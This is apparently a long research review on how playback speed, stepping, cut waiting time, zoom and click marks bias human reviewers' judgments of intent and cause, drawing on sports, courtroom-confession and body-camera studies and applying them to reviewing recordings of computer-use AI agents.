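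In the second, third and fourth experiments, ratings of intent rose as the videos became slower. In the first, however, the 98 participants noticed that the acts lasted longer but did not rate the longer acts as significantly more intentional, according to *Der Einfluss der Videogeschwindigkeit auf die Beurteilung sportlicher Handlungen* (Schütz, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that contains an earlier manuscript of this work.

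In the second and third experiments, playback speed had a fairly small effect on intent ratings, explaining about 9% and 3% of the variation after setting aside differences between individual viewers. The corresponding figures for duration estimates were 77% and 89%. If felt time drives the bias, a large change in felt time produces only a small change in judged intent.

The second experiment added three or four bystanders behind a window, who threw up their arms after the harmful act in half of the videos and did nothing in the rest. Intent ratings were still rising at the slowest speed when the bystanders reacted, but otherwise rose only until the act lasted 1.5 seconds and then fell. Schütz suggests that the longest version gave viewers time to reconsider their first impression, unless a strong cue such as the reaction kept bringing them back to it. The third experiment added cheering,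 booing or construction noise, none of which reliably changed the ratings.

The lack of bystanders and noise in the first experiment's scenes probably does not explain why it found no effect. In a further experiment in the dissertation, Schütz showed the same bare scenes to 63 people during breaks in a 45-minute session on an exercise bike, and slower videos again produced higher intent ratings. Everyone in that experiment exercised, so it cannot show whether exercise made a difference. The first result may just reflect how much a small effect varies from sample to sample.

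Results from stick figures are also hard to interpret because an animation has no original speed. If a figure takes two seconds to swing an axe, a viewer can reasonably conclude that the character swings slowly and has time to stop. This supports the idea that slow acts look more deliberate, but the viewer isn't necessarily mistaken. In a slowed recording of a real event, the person never had the extra time. The fourth experiment in the published paper is therefore the most relevant, because it found the same rise with real footage.

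The camera angle also changes what viewers see around an act. Half of the officials in Mather and Breivik's study saw only wide shots, and the other half saw only tight shots from a different camera. The angle had no detectable effect on how often they called an act deliberate, and it did not change the effect of slow motion. But the researchers did not choose the shots to favour one of the two players, so this result has little bearing on a zoom that follows one party around the screen.

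### How strong the effect looks

| Study | Viewers | Material | Judgment | Effect of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruso and colleagues, first four experiments | 1,610 non-experts | A murder and a football tackle | Time to act, intent | Both higher |
| Spitz and colleagues | 88 elite referees | 60 football tackles | Card | Harsher, with no change in accuracy |
| Mather and Breivik | 80 elite officials | 60 football incidents | Contact, deliberateness, punishment | No overall rise; sharper split between yellow-card and red-card offences |
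| Hüttner and colleagues | Two groups, one told the speed | Basketball fouls | Duration, intent | Both higher; the rise in intent remained with the label |
| Ribatti and colleagues | 300 adults | One assault | Intent and three other ratings | Intent unchanged overall; higher for "kill", lower for "hit" |
| Schütz and colleagues | 380 participants | Stick figures and sports footage | Duration, intent | Intent higher in three of four experiments |

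Expertise alone does not explain the disagreement. Mather and Breivik have expertise in mind when they limit their conclusions to elite officials, but the referees in the study by Spitz and colleagues were also elite, and slow motion still made them harsher. Training may protect some of people's judgments, but not all of them.

The number of clips is a more convincing explanation. Caruso and colleagues tested many people on very little footage. Their football experiment, as Mather and Breivik point out, used a single tackle. A large sample of viewers makes it more certain that slowing that tackle changed how people saw it, but doesn't show that slowing other tackles would have the same effect. If Mather and Breivik had tested only yellow-card incidents, they might have concluded that slow motion makes acts look less deliberate. The bus study, which used one video, has the same weakness.

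The question format may also have affected the results, because Mather and Breivik offered only two answers, "deliberate" and "not deliberate". A viewer who already thinks a player acted deliberately cannot report becoming more certain in slow motion, as they could on a sliding scale. This could hide a small effect, but it would not explain why the yellow-card incidents moved in the opposite direction.

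Slower playback does seem to make acts look more deliberate to people without special training, but only modestly. Three separate research groups have found that intent ratings rise as playback slows, using footage of a shooting, basketball fouls and other sports. The rise seems to be well under the fourfold difference estimated from simulated juries, and some acts may not show it at all. There is good evidence that slow motion can change the punishments elite officials give, but the best direct test of how much intent they perceive found no general increase.

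People who review agents may be less resistant to the effect of slower playback than Mather and Breivik's officials, who spend their working lives applying one set of written rules to the same kinds of physical contact. An engineer may know software well but lack comparable practice in judging whether a click was deliberate. A manager watching a recording after a complaint would probably have even less practice.

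These experiments can't show which speed leads to the right judgment, because nobody knows for certain what the robber or the tackler intended. When viewers rate the same event differently at two speeds, at least one rating must be wrong, but it could be the one made at normal speed. For agent runs, a trace with complete screenshots and text can sometimes show which rating is right, as it does in the constructed example.

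## What do stepping and cutting out waiting time do to a reviewer's sense of time?

Reviewers are more likely to step through an agent's run or watch it with the waits cut out than to slow it down, which they have little reason to do. Slow motion keeps an act's movement and proportions, since at quarter speed everything takes four times as long. Stepping removes the movement and holds each frame until the reviewer moves on, so a six-second wait can look the same as a wait of a tenth of a second, and a continuous run becomes a list of separate acts. Idle cutting keeps the acts at normal speed but deletes what happened between them.

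The experiments below all used video of people and varied either playback speed or the pause before a movement. None tested stepping or cutting out waiting time. Applying their results to agent replays is therefore an inference.

### Guessing how long an act really took

Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, analysed the answers of 177 people who watched short films of a woman shaking dice, pouring tea and lighting candles. In real time, the acts took 5 to 7 seconds. Each participant saw one act at normal speed, one slowed down by a factor of 2.3 and one sped up by the same factor. They watched each film several times, and learned only after each viewing what they had to estimate.

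When participants estimated the length of the real act in seconds, their estimates were on average 34% too long in slow motion, about 17% too short at normal speed and 22% too short in time lapse. On these averages, a 6.5-second act would seem to have lasted 8.7 seconds in slow motion, 5.4 at normal speed and 5.1 in time lapse.

Slowing the film down therefore changed the estimates a lot, while speeding it up hardly changed them, and the difference between normal speed and time lapse could be due to chance. That difference was clearer when participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought the act had lasted: they held it 14% too long after slow motion, about 28% too short after normal speed and 37% too short after time lapse. Someone who watches a run at double speed will probably underestimate how long things took, but might do nearly as badly at normal speed. The error could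 be worse at 8×, since Sperl's conference abstract *From slow motion to time lapse* reports that people misjudge playback speed more as it moves further from normal.

Steinhof and colleagues also checked whether people work out the real duration by multiplying how long the clip seemed by how fast it seemed to play. At normal speed and in time lapse, this product was within about a third of a second of participants' answers, on average. In slow motion, the product was close to the true duration, but participants' answers were about two seconds longer, so misjudging the speed does not seem to fully explain their answers.

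Participants thought the slowed clips ran for about 39% less time than they actually did. In *Slow motion in films and video clips*, Wöllner, Hammerschmidt and Albrecht (2018) found a similar pattern with scenes from films, ballet and sport, as viewers underestimated the running time of slow-motion scenes more than that of real-time ones. People seem to feel that the event lasts a long time even though the clip seems short.

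Stepping removes both numbers in that multiplication. A stepped run has no playback speed, and its running time depends only on how fast the reviewer steps. Unless the viewer displays times, the reviewer has to guess from the content how long the run took, and the percentages above can't be used to predict whether that guess would be too long or too short.

Cutting idle time creates a different problem, because the pointer and the typing still move at normal speed and nothing prompts the reviewer to correct for the missing minutes. A screen recording also offers few clues to its playback speed. Steinhof and colleagues describe earlier research in which people had more trouble noticing altered speed in scenes such as water waves than in scenes that included human movement. A mostly still web page probably offers even fewer clues.

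### Does a pause look like thought?

If slow motion makes an act look deliberate by suggesting that the person had time to think, a longer pause before the act might do the same. The best test of this idea developed from a study by Moore and Pope (2014), *The intentionality bias and schizotypy*. They showed 35 people 24 clips of a hand with one finger strapped to a key. They told participants that in some clips the person pressed the key and in others a pulley pulled the finger down. In fact, the pulley caused the same movement in every clip.

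Participants judged the movement intentional on 64.2% of trials, leaning towards intention when the picture did not reveal the cause. A reviewer who sees a click without reasoning text also cannot see what caused it, although people have far more experience of fingers pressing keys on purpose than of software doing so.

The finger began to move after one of three delays, but Moore and Pope do not report whether the delay made a difference. Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, suspected it might have. They filmed two people with a similar device and used six pauses, from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds. They made each pause by holding a single frame still and adding grain so that it looked like live video. This is closer to stepping than changing playback speed is, since the viewer sees a frozen picture and then the act. But the participants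 did not know the picture was frozen and could not choose how long to look at it.

Among the 41 people in the analysis, the length of the pause had no overall effect on how often they called the movement intentional. The researchers then compared a bent finger, which looks like a finger pressing a button, with a straight one. With the bent finger, people called the movement intentional 72% of the time after a pause of 0.4 seconds and 60% of the time after about 1.7 seconds. With the straight finger, the pause made no detectable difference.

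Tidoni and colleagues conclude that the longer a plausible-looking act takes to start, the less intentional it appears, but this claim is stronger than their data support. They report a reliable difference between only one pair of pauses, which did not include the longest. The finger's posture affected judgments much more than the length of the pause did. In the first half of the session, people called the bent finger's movement intentional 72% of the time and the straight finger's 25%.

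Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that any extra time before an act makes it look more chosen. Slow motion also stretches the act itself, and perhaps the slow movement matters more than the wait. People may expect a key press to come within a certain time and find a late one odd. Participants also answered a narrower question, whether the person or the device moved the finger, and were not asked whether the person foresaw the result.

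In the constructed example, the dialog is open for 1.7 seconds before the click on "Delete", almost exactly as long as the pause that made the bent finger look less intentional. Viewers may therefore not take this gap for thought. But the two cases may differ, because viewers can imagine the agent reading the dialog, while a resting hand has nothing to read.

### One beating as ten decisions

A lawyer or an expert can also tell viewers what a pause means. This happened when four Los Angeles police officers stood trial for using excessive force against Rodney King, a Black motorist. A bystander had filmed officers striking King with metal batons on 3 March 1991, and both sides relied on the tape. *Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) analyses how the defence taught the jury to watch it.

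A defence expert testified that the tape showed "ten distinct uses of force, rather than one single use of force". He said the officers escalated the force, reduced it, went through "an assessment period", and then escalated again. A defence lawyer took him through the recording by its time code. At one point, the lawyer read out the time, said that they could see a blow, and asked whether it marked the end of a period of de-escalation. The expert agreed.

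In this description, each blow follows from a fresh judgment about whether King was still resisting. A viewer who watches the tape without the commentary sees officers repeatedly hitting a man on the ground. There are gaps between the blows, but the tape can't show that the officers used them to assess anything.

The number ten was also a choice. By Goodwin's count, the officers hit King 47 times with their clubs, so a lawyer could present the beating as one act, ten or 47. The prosecutor also divided the beating when he asked one of the officers whether each blow was reasonable.

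Another defence expert, Sergeant Charles Duke, saw deliberation in an even shorter piece of the recording. He testified that officers learn to evaluate a suspect, and that they were doing so "in the last two frames. Or three frames." If he meant frames of ordinary American videotape, which runs at about 30 a second, three frames would last a tenth of a second.

The defence also used still photographs, but of King's movements rather than the blows. Near the start of the tape, King runs towards the officers, which is hard to make out because it happens quickly, in the dark and out of focus. A defence lawyer had individual frames cropped, enlarged and pasted in order on a display more than a metre long. Goodwin points out that each image stayed in front of the jurors instead of vanishing when the next one arrived, so they could go back over the sequence at leisure. A row of screenshots lets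 a reviewer do the same with an agent's run. The lawyer called the movement "a charge". King later testified that he ran because an officer had threatened to kill him, and a row of stills can fit either account.

The first jury acquitted the officers. Norman Garland, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he "couldn't see how there was any defense" until he saw the tape in slow motion. At a second trial, with mostly the same evidence, prosecutors offered other interpretations of the movements on the tape, and the jury convicted two of the four officers. Goodwin's study is a close reading of testimony, so it cannot separate the effect of stopping the tape from the effect of what the experts said about it.

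Looking deliberate helped the officers in this case because the defence argued that measured force was proper police work. Stepping could similarly make an agent look more careful than it is, since a tidy list of looking, clicking and looking again may suggest that it checks its work. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable.

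Dividing an agent's run into steps is easier to justify than dividing the beating, because each new request to the model is a separate computation. But the rows in a viewer may not match those requests. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, completed OSWorld tasks in an average of 5.9 batches of actions. If a viewer gives each action in a batch its own row, one choice looks like several.

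### The deleted record in four modes

The following table shows how long a reviewer of the constructed example sees the dialog, and how long the whole wait between the agent's screenshot and the click on "Delete" lasts in the replay. The last row is for a replay viewer that shows the agent's own screenshots instead of the video.

| How the reviewer watches | Whole wait before the click | Dialog visible before the click |
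|---|---|---|
| Real time | 6.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Quarter speed | 24.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Four times speed | About 1.6 s | About 0.4 s |
| Stepping through the video | No limit | No limit |
| Stepping through the agent's screenshots | No limit | Never |

The agent's own exposure to the dialog is zero in every row. At quarter speed, the reviewer can read the dialog and may feel that the agent could have read it too. At four times speed, the dialog flashes up just before the click. The reviewer might miss it and conclude that the agent went looking for a delete button. Or the reviewer might think the agent clicked by accident because a box popped up under the pointer, which would be close to the truth.

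Stepping through the video is probably the riskiest of the four modes for judging deliberateness. The reviewer stops on the frame with the open dialog, reads the question, perhaps thinks about the right answer, and then moves on to the click. Nothing in the frame shows that it comes from a gap of 1.7 seconds. Having deliberated about the deletion, the reviewer can easily assume that the agent did too. This is a prediction from how the display works, and the experiments above do not test it.

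Stepping through the agent's own screenshots has the opposite effect. The screenshot before the click shows the page with "Next" on it and no dialog. If the replay viewer marks the click's coordinates on that screenshot, the mark lands on "Next". The reviewer can see at once that the agent's input did not show the deletion, which is hard to learn from the video at any speed. This only works if the viewer shows the screenshot the model received, not one taken at the moment of the click.

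Aggarwal and colleagues describe a real run with a similar gap. Their faster connection between the agent and the desktop cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from the usual two or three seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. The agent opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot before the dialog had appeared. It took no other action, and 5.8 seconds later it requested another screenshot, which showed the dialog open.

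The researchers suggest that a wait of about 100 milliseconds would have been enough for the dialog to appear. A continuous video of this run would therefore have shown an open dialog and an idle agent for more than five seconds, as if the agent were hesitating over where to save the file. The two screenshots show that it was still working from a screenshot without the dialog. But a reviewer who sees only the two screenshots side by side, without timestamps, would not know about the delay.

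### What a second means for a model

The expert at the King trial called the gaps between blows periods of assessment. Some computation does take place between an agent's clicks, which makes it tempting to treat those gaps in the same way. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) breaks down the running time of two agents. Model calls for planning and reflection took up 76% to 96% of one agent's time, and calls for planning and judging took up 91% to 96% of the other's.

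Other agents spend more of their time outside calls to the model. In Su and colleagues' unmodified runs with the larger of their two models, an average task took 666 seconds, of which about 197 (30%) fell outside these calls. Part of this time is a fixed delay that a developer programs after each action, ranging from nothing to 10 seconds across the official OSWorld scripts for different agents. The rest can include carrying out the action, waiting for the application to respond and sending data over a network. All of these look the same in a recording because nothing moves.

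Even the model's computing time is a poor measure of deliberation. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same tasks at different reasoning settings. The text it generated is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Average per task | Low setting | Medium setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| Time | 492 s | 268 s |
| Steps | 56.0 | 32.5 |
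| Tokens generated | 1,598 | 4,125 |

Dividing these averages gives about 8.8 seconds and 29 tokens per step at the low setting, and 8.2 seconds and 127 tokens at the medium one. The model wrote more than four times as much per step at the medium setting, yet the steps took no longer. A reviewer who judged by the pauses would have missed the extra reasoning. Judging by total time would have been more misleading, since the agent took almost twice as long at the low setting. There, it often repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

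These are rough figures for one model, and in other comparisons more reasoning did take more time. Gemini 3.8 Flash took about twice as long at its medium setting as at its low one, though both scored 91.6%. The length of a pause also depends on the provider's servers, whose speed can change from month to month. *OSWorld-Human* attributes the long planning calls to the amount of text the model has to process, so an agent that keeps its whole history in context may pause longer late in a run simply because there is more history.

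A single pause may even include computation that was discarded. Su and colleagues' monitoring program can cancel the model's work when the screen changes and start again with a new screenshot. In the video, the two attempts look like one long hesitation before the click.

Removing the pauses does not solve the problem, because a fast sequence of clicks may make the agent look skilled and sure of itself, or reckless. Either impression comes from the editing, since the agent took several seconds over each step whether or not the replay shows the pauses. The time-lapse results from Steinhof and colleagues are the closest evidence, but time lapse speeds up the actions as well as the gaps between them, and the researchers did not ask about intent.

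Cutting idle time can also remove the one kind of wait that the agent chose. Many agents have an explicit "wait" action, which they can use while a page loads. In a web agent analysed in *MyAG* (2026), it took the most time per use of any action on the page. Waiting for a page to settle before clicking is sensible, but if the software cuts that wait as idle time, a reviewer without a log can't tell the careful run from one in which the agent clicked straight away.

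## Does keeping the view on one party make that party look like the cause?

Keeping the view on one party makes that party look like the cause in most of the experiments, though the size of the effect varies and most of the evidence comes from filmed police interrogations. Viewers are more likely to call a confession voluntary when the camera faces the suspect than when it shows the suspect and the detective side by side. Results with police body cameras are less consistent. All of these experiments used footage of people, so any conclusion drawn from them about zoom, click marks or event lists in a replay viewer is a prediction.

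### From a chair to a camera

In 1975, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske ran the classic demonstration of illusory causation. They had two people chat while observers watched from different seats around them, and each observer then rated how much influence each person had had on the conversation. As Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2005) recount in *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, observers attributed more influence to whichever person they were facing, even though they had all watched the same conversation.

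Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, showed 24 students a mock interrogation in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting, and she denies it but eventually confesses. Three groups of eight saw the interrogation on different tapes, one focused on the suspect, one focused on the detective, and one that showed both equally. The suspect-focus group thought the detective had used a small degree of coercion, the equal-focus group a moderate degree, and the detective-focus group a large degree.

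Eight people per tape is a very small sample, but larger experiments later found the same pattern. Psychologists call it camera perspective bias, which is illusory causation produced by where the camera points. An equal-focus view gives both parties the same prominence. The bias matters in practice because police usually point the camera at the suspect when they film interrogations, according to the review *Illusory Causation in the Courtroom*.

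Viewers in these experiments judge whether a confession was the suspect's own doing or the detective's. That question mixes causal responsibility with deliberateness.

### One confession, three experiments

Many of the later experiments use the case of Bradley Page, a college student convicted of killing his girlfriend, Bibi Lee. Detectives falsely told Page that someone had seen him near her grave and that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. They then suggested that he close his eyes and imagine how he might have killed her. He did, but retracted his account two hours later when he learned that the police considered it a confession.

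Actors re-enacted about 30 minutes of the interrogation while two cameras filmed them. One camera showed the suspect from the front, with the detective's head and shoulder in the foreground, and the other showed both men in profile. The two tapes therefore differed only in camera angle.

*Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2002) put these tapes into a simulated trial, filmed in a real courtroom with a retired judge and two practising attorneys. The trial included three witnesses for each side and took participants more than four hours. In two other experiments, students saw the confession without the rest of the trial. These were the 2005 study of attributional complexity (a habit of looking for complex explanations of behaviour) and *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, 2001).

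| Experiment | Viewers | Judgment | Camera on both | Camera on suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 63 students | Confession voluntary | 42% | 75% |
| Attributional complexity | 91 students | Confession voluntary | 45% | 64% |
| Attributional complexity | The same 91 | Suspect guilty | 83% | 96% |
| Full trial | 132 students, 73 other adults | Confession voluntary | 16% | 31% |
| Full trial | The same 205 | Suspect guilty | 15% | 31% |

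Pointing the camera at the suspect raised every figure by 13 to 33 percentage points. In the full trial, it doubled the share of guilty verdicts.

But the rest of the evidence seems to matter far more than the camera. At least 83% of viewers who saw only the confession found Page guilty, whichever tape they saw, compared with at most 31% of those who also saw the trial. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and procedures, but it suggests that a reviewer who sees a recording together with the instruction, the log and the page's history is much better placed to judge than one who sees the recording alone, though the camera would still influence both.

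### Remedies that did not work

In the full trial, Lassiter and colleagues also tested whether a judge's instruction would help. The judge told some jurors to consider whether the confession was reliable and fairly obtained. He gave others the same instruction and also warned them not to let the camera's perspective influence them. He spoke either just before the confession or at the end of the trial, and a fifth group received no instruction. The instructions had no significant effect, either on their own or in combination with the camera angle.

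This is weaker evidence against warnings than it sounds. Without any instruction, 38% of suspect-focus viewers and 11% of equal-focus viewers voted guilty. When the judge warned jurors about the camera beforehand, the figures were 25% (5 of 20) and 20% (4 of 20). The smaller gap may be luck, but with groups this small, the effect of a warning that halved the bias could easily go undetected. *The body-worn camera perspective bias* (Boivin, Gendron and colleagues, 2017) cites later evidence that extensive instructions before the video may partly reduce the effect.

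Making people expect to justify their judgments did not help either. In the accountability study, the researchers told some students that they would have to explain their decision to a local judge, and scheduled an appointment. These students named an average of 4.33 aspects of the confession that had mattered to them, compared with 2.77 among students who expected no such meeting, and coders rated their reasoning as more complex. Yet 73% of them called the confession voluntary when the camera faced the suspect, compared with 41% when it showed both men. Among the other students, the figures were 76% and 43%.

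An engineer who has to defend a finding at a post-mortem is in much the same position as those students. The engineer will probably examine the recording more carefully, but the way it is framed may still make one explanation look more likely.

Skill at causal reasoning did not protect viewers from the effect of camera focus. Among people who scored higher for attributional complexity in the 2005 study, 52% of equal-focus viewers and 85% of suspect-focus viewers judged the confession voluntary. Among lower scorers, the figures were 35% and 46%. The gap was wider among the higher scorers, but that difference could be due to chance.

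Professional experience of judging confessions may not prevent this bias either. In 2007, Lassiter's group tested a small sample of 21 judges and 24 police officers, and the camera's perspective altered some of their judgments of whether a confession was voluntary.

### Why thinking harder does not help

The failed remedies all targeted the viewer's reasoning. The bias seems to begin earlier, while the viewer is still taking in the scene.

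*Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three experiments that tested this directly. Participants saw a photograph of the apparent victim, then watched the confession while some kept picturing the victim's face and others rehearsed an eight-digit number. Both tasks take effort, but picturing a face uses the same mental resources as seeing. Only picturing the face disrupted the bias.

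Lassiter and colleagues trace the bias to how viewers divide an interaction into meaningful units as they watch. When viewers think carefully about the interaction afterwards, they have to work with the units they have already picked out.

In a further experiment, reported in *Criminal Confessions on Videotape*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001) asked 138 students how voluntary and how believable the Page confession was. The suspect-focus tape raised the average voluntariness score from 17.14 to 19.01, on a scale from 3 to 27, but had no detectable effect on how truthful the suspect seemed. So viewers can agree about what happened but disagree about who caused it. Two people reviewing the deleted record could likewise agree that the click landed on "Delete" but disagree about how much of the loss to attribute to the agent.

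### Which picture is misleading?

As with playback speed, a difference in judgments does not show which version leads to the right answer. Lassiter and colleagues consider the suspect-focus tape biased because equal-focus tapes produced much the same judgments as audio recordings and written transcripts. That argument is reasonable, but the comparison with transcripts has not given consistent results. In the shoplifting experiment, transcript readers' judgments were closest to those of people who watched the detective.

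In their second trial simulation, 42 adults watched the Page trial with either a version that kept the camera on the interrogator or the equal-focus version, and then deliberated in groups. By the researchers' figures, the interrogator-focus version lowered the conviction rate by 35%. The result is less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treated the jurors as independent even though they had deliberated together for up to 45 minutes.

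Nobody has conclusively established whether Page was innocent, so the researchers point to another simulation, based on Peter Reilly, who confessed to killing his mother and was later cleared by evidence. In that simulation, judgments were most accurate when the camera focused on the interrogator. But a camera angle that makes every suspect look pressured will lead to accurate judgments of innocent suspects and might lead to inaccurate judgments of guilty ones. The researchers acknowledge that this still needed testing.

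A reviewer judging an agent could make the same mistake in reverse. If a display kept the web page in view and hid the agent's clicks, every failure might look like the page's fault.

### Real tapes and independent tests

Actors in simulated confessions may not behave like frightened suspects. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations*, therefore used police tapes of real suspects. In one of their two experiments, they edited a tape that showed both parties equally into a suspect-focus version and an interrogator-focus version. The bias appeared with these tapes too, so reframing a single recording after the event can change judgments.

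Most of these confession experiments come from Lassiter and his collaborators, and several reuse the Page re-enactment. Boivin and colleagues list extensions by other teams, including work in Korea and studies of child witnesses and car drivers, so the effect does not depend on one laboratory or one tape. In their own experiment, however, they mostly failed to find the effect.

In one study, 231 people at a university, mostly undergraduates, and 202 police candidates watched a staged 35-second incident in which a man in a mental health crisis threatens two officers with a baseball bat and one officer shoots him. Each person saw it from either a surveillance camera or an officer's body camera. The camera angle had no significant effect on how appropriate either group thought the shooting was.

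Among the university participants, the angle made no detectable difference to anything else. Among the police candidates, it affected some answers, but not consistently for or against the officer. Candidates who saw the body-camera version were less likely to say that the officer should never have fired (11% against 21%) and more likely to say that he fired too early (32% against 18%). They were less in favour of promoting the officers, but also of disciplining the one who fired. The researchers suspect that the man looked further away through the body camera. If so, the differences come from how viewers judged distance and have little to do with who is most noticeable.

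In another experiment, 330 people watched a simulated use of force through a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three. The angle had no direct effect on how they judged the encounter, but their existing attitudes to the police influenced how they interpreted some of the angles. Mather and Breivik also found no effect when they compared wide and tight football shots, although neither of their angles favoured one player.

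These null results mostly concern whether an act was acceptable, which depends on the viewer's values and on the rules, while the confession studies concern who caused something. The camera may influence judgments of cause more than judgments of acceptability, but some of the body-camera experiments below also found effects on blame and punishment.

### When the actor is barely in the picture

A body camera shows what is in front of the officer but little of the officer, while a dashboard camera usually shows the officer from the outside. Turner, Caruso and colleagues compared the two in eight experiments with 2,119 participants (*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, 2019).

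In the first experiment, people watched two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the intent behind the officers' acts at 5.10 with body-camera footage and 5.61 with dash-camera footage. They also assigned less blame and recommended less punishment after watching the body-camera footage. In two further experiments, one person bumped into another in what could easily have been an accident, and body-camera footage again led to lower ratings of intent.

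The researchers tested whether body-camera viewers excuse the officer because they imagine themselves in his place. They asked some viewers to imagine what the officer was thinking, and this made no difference to their judgments. *Explaining the Body-Worn Camera Perspective Bias* (Boivin, Faubert and colleagues, 2020) reports that first-person footage does encourage viewers to imagine themselves in the scene, but mainly when they are experienced officers, who know what such a situation is like.

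Turner and colleagues then filmed four plainly intentional acts, such as tipping over a cup and kicking over a bin. The average ratings of intent from two experiments show what happened when they varied how much of the actor was visible:

| What the viewer could see | First experiment (308 people) | Second experiment (425 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Body camera, actor's body hidden | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Body camera, actor's arms or feet visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
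| Outside view of the whole actor | 6.40 | 6.61 |
| Body hidden, with the actor's name and photograph | – | 5.48 |

Showing a moving arm removed the difference in ratings between the two cameras, while adding a name and a face had almost no effect. (The paper states at one point that ratings were higher with the photograph than with visible arms, but its averages show the reverse.) Across all 26 videos in the eight experiments, the share of time the actor was visible predicted the ratings, and the type of camera no longer mattered after the researchers accounted for this.

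Jones, Crozier and Strange (2019), in *Look there!*, describe their first study as consistent with these findings.

Unusually, the right answer is known here, because the people who tipped over the cup and kicked the bin meant to do it. Hiding the actor's body caused viewers to underestimate that intent, so it made their judgments less accurate rather than removing a bias.

### Where a screen recording fits

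An ordinary screen recording is more like body-camera footage than a filmed confession. The page fills the frame, and viewers see it change without seeing the agent that changes it. If the findings from police video carry over, viewers of a plain recording should attribute less intent to the agent than they would if they could see it acting, and some may attribute too little.

The comparison has limits. A body camera shows roughly what was in front of the officer, but Boivin and colleagues warn that it may also record things the officer never noticed. The gap between what a replay shows and what the agent took in is wider, because the agent's input contains only occasional screenshots. There is also no neutral outside view of an agent, so "less than they would otherwise" has no fixed baseline.

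An unzoomed recording shows both the agent's pointer and the page, as an equal-focus view would, but viewers may not attend to them equally. Ratcliff, Lassiter and colleagues found that race could unbalance an equal-focus recording. When a suspect from a racial minority faced a white interrogator, the suspect stood out, and viewers judged the confession more voluntary. A moving pointer stands out in a similar way on a still page because, although it is tiny, it is the only thing that moves for long stretches.

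In a plain recording, the agent has no visible body, which should make it seem less like the cause, but its pointer is the only moving object, which should have the opposite effect. Turner and colleagues' results with moving arms suggest that movement has a large effect, though a pointer doesn't look alive the way an arm does. When the recording omits the pointer, as Chrome recordings normally do, only the first prediction applies.

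Agent-centred framing is any display choice that draws attention to the agent's actions more than to the rest of the screen. Zoom, click marks and event lists all do this, but each hides something different, and the most closely related experiment differs for each.

### Predictions for zoom

Cursor-following zoom enlarges the pointer and whatever lies under it. At 2× zoom, the frame shows only a quarter of the screen, so on a 1280 × 720 display the reviewer sees a 640 × 360 area around the pointer. An error banner at the top of the page or a pop-up in the far corner is out of view, as is any task instruction shown in a side panel.

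The closest match to a replay zoomed in on the agent is the real police tape that Lassiter and colleagues reframed from equal focus to suspect focus. In both cases, an editor makes one of two parties fill most of the frame. The prediction is that when something outside the zoomed area contributed to a failure, reviewers who see the zoomed replay will assign the agent more of the causal responsibility than reviewers who see the whole screen.

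There is less reason to expect a higher rating for deliberateness. A closer view of a suspect's face in a confession tape may seem to reveal what he is thinking, but a cursor shows only where it is pointing, however close the view.

Zoom could also make the page's role easier to see when the important event happens under the pointer. In the constructed example, the dialog opens exactly where the agent is about to click, so a zoomed recording might make it more noticeable, although it could cut off part of the dialog's text. Devin's recorder would zoom out during the wait and show the rest of the page, but only briefly, because it also shortens waits.

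A test limited to failures in which the agent clicked the wrong thing on an unchanging page would probably reveal no problem with zoom, because the pointer is the right place to look in those runs.

### Predictions for click ripples and other marks

A ripple, pointer trail or key label makes an action more noticeable without cropping the screen, but it draws attention away from the rest of the page. If an error message appears in the corner while a ripple spreads around the pointer, both are visible, but the reviewer may well be looking at the ripple. Some marks also cover or replace information, as Warp's "typing…" label does.

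The closest match is Turner and colleagues' comparison of the hidden actor with the visible arms and feet. A ripple gives the agent something like a hand, so reviewers will probably rate a marked click as more deliberate than the same click without a mark. A fixed label with the agent's name or logo should have little effect, just as the name and photograph had little effect.

The higher rating is an error for some clicks but not others. If the agent chose the act with its effect in mind, the mark may correct a rating that would otherwise be too low, as the arm did for the person tipping over the cup. In the constructed example, the same mark appears on "Delete", which the agent had never seen, so any increase in the rating for choosing to delete the record would be overattribution.

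A moving arm can also provide real evidence of the actor's mental state. Turner and colleagues suggest that it gives viewers subtle cues, perhaps because a person who swings at a cup moves differently from one who brushes against it. A recorder draws the same ripple for every click, whether or not the agent's screenshot was out of date, so ripples should have a weaker effect than arms if such cues explain the result. If being noticeable is enough, ripples could have a similar effect without giving the reviewer any evidence of what the agent had represented.

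### Predictions for event lists

A list with one row per action emphasizes the agent's actions and omits what happens on screen between them. A dialog that opens by itself, for example, gets no row. The instruction may sit above the first row, out of sight by the time the reviewer has scrolled down to the failure.

The closest experiments compared text with video. In Turner and colleagues' last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service read a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Those who only read the report rated the officer's intent at 2.10 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.09 for those who also saw body-camera footage and 3.63 for those who also saw dash-camera footage. Similarly, people who read transcripts of confessions rated them as less voluntary than people who watched video focused on the suspect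 did.

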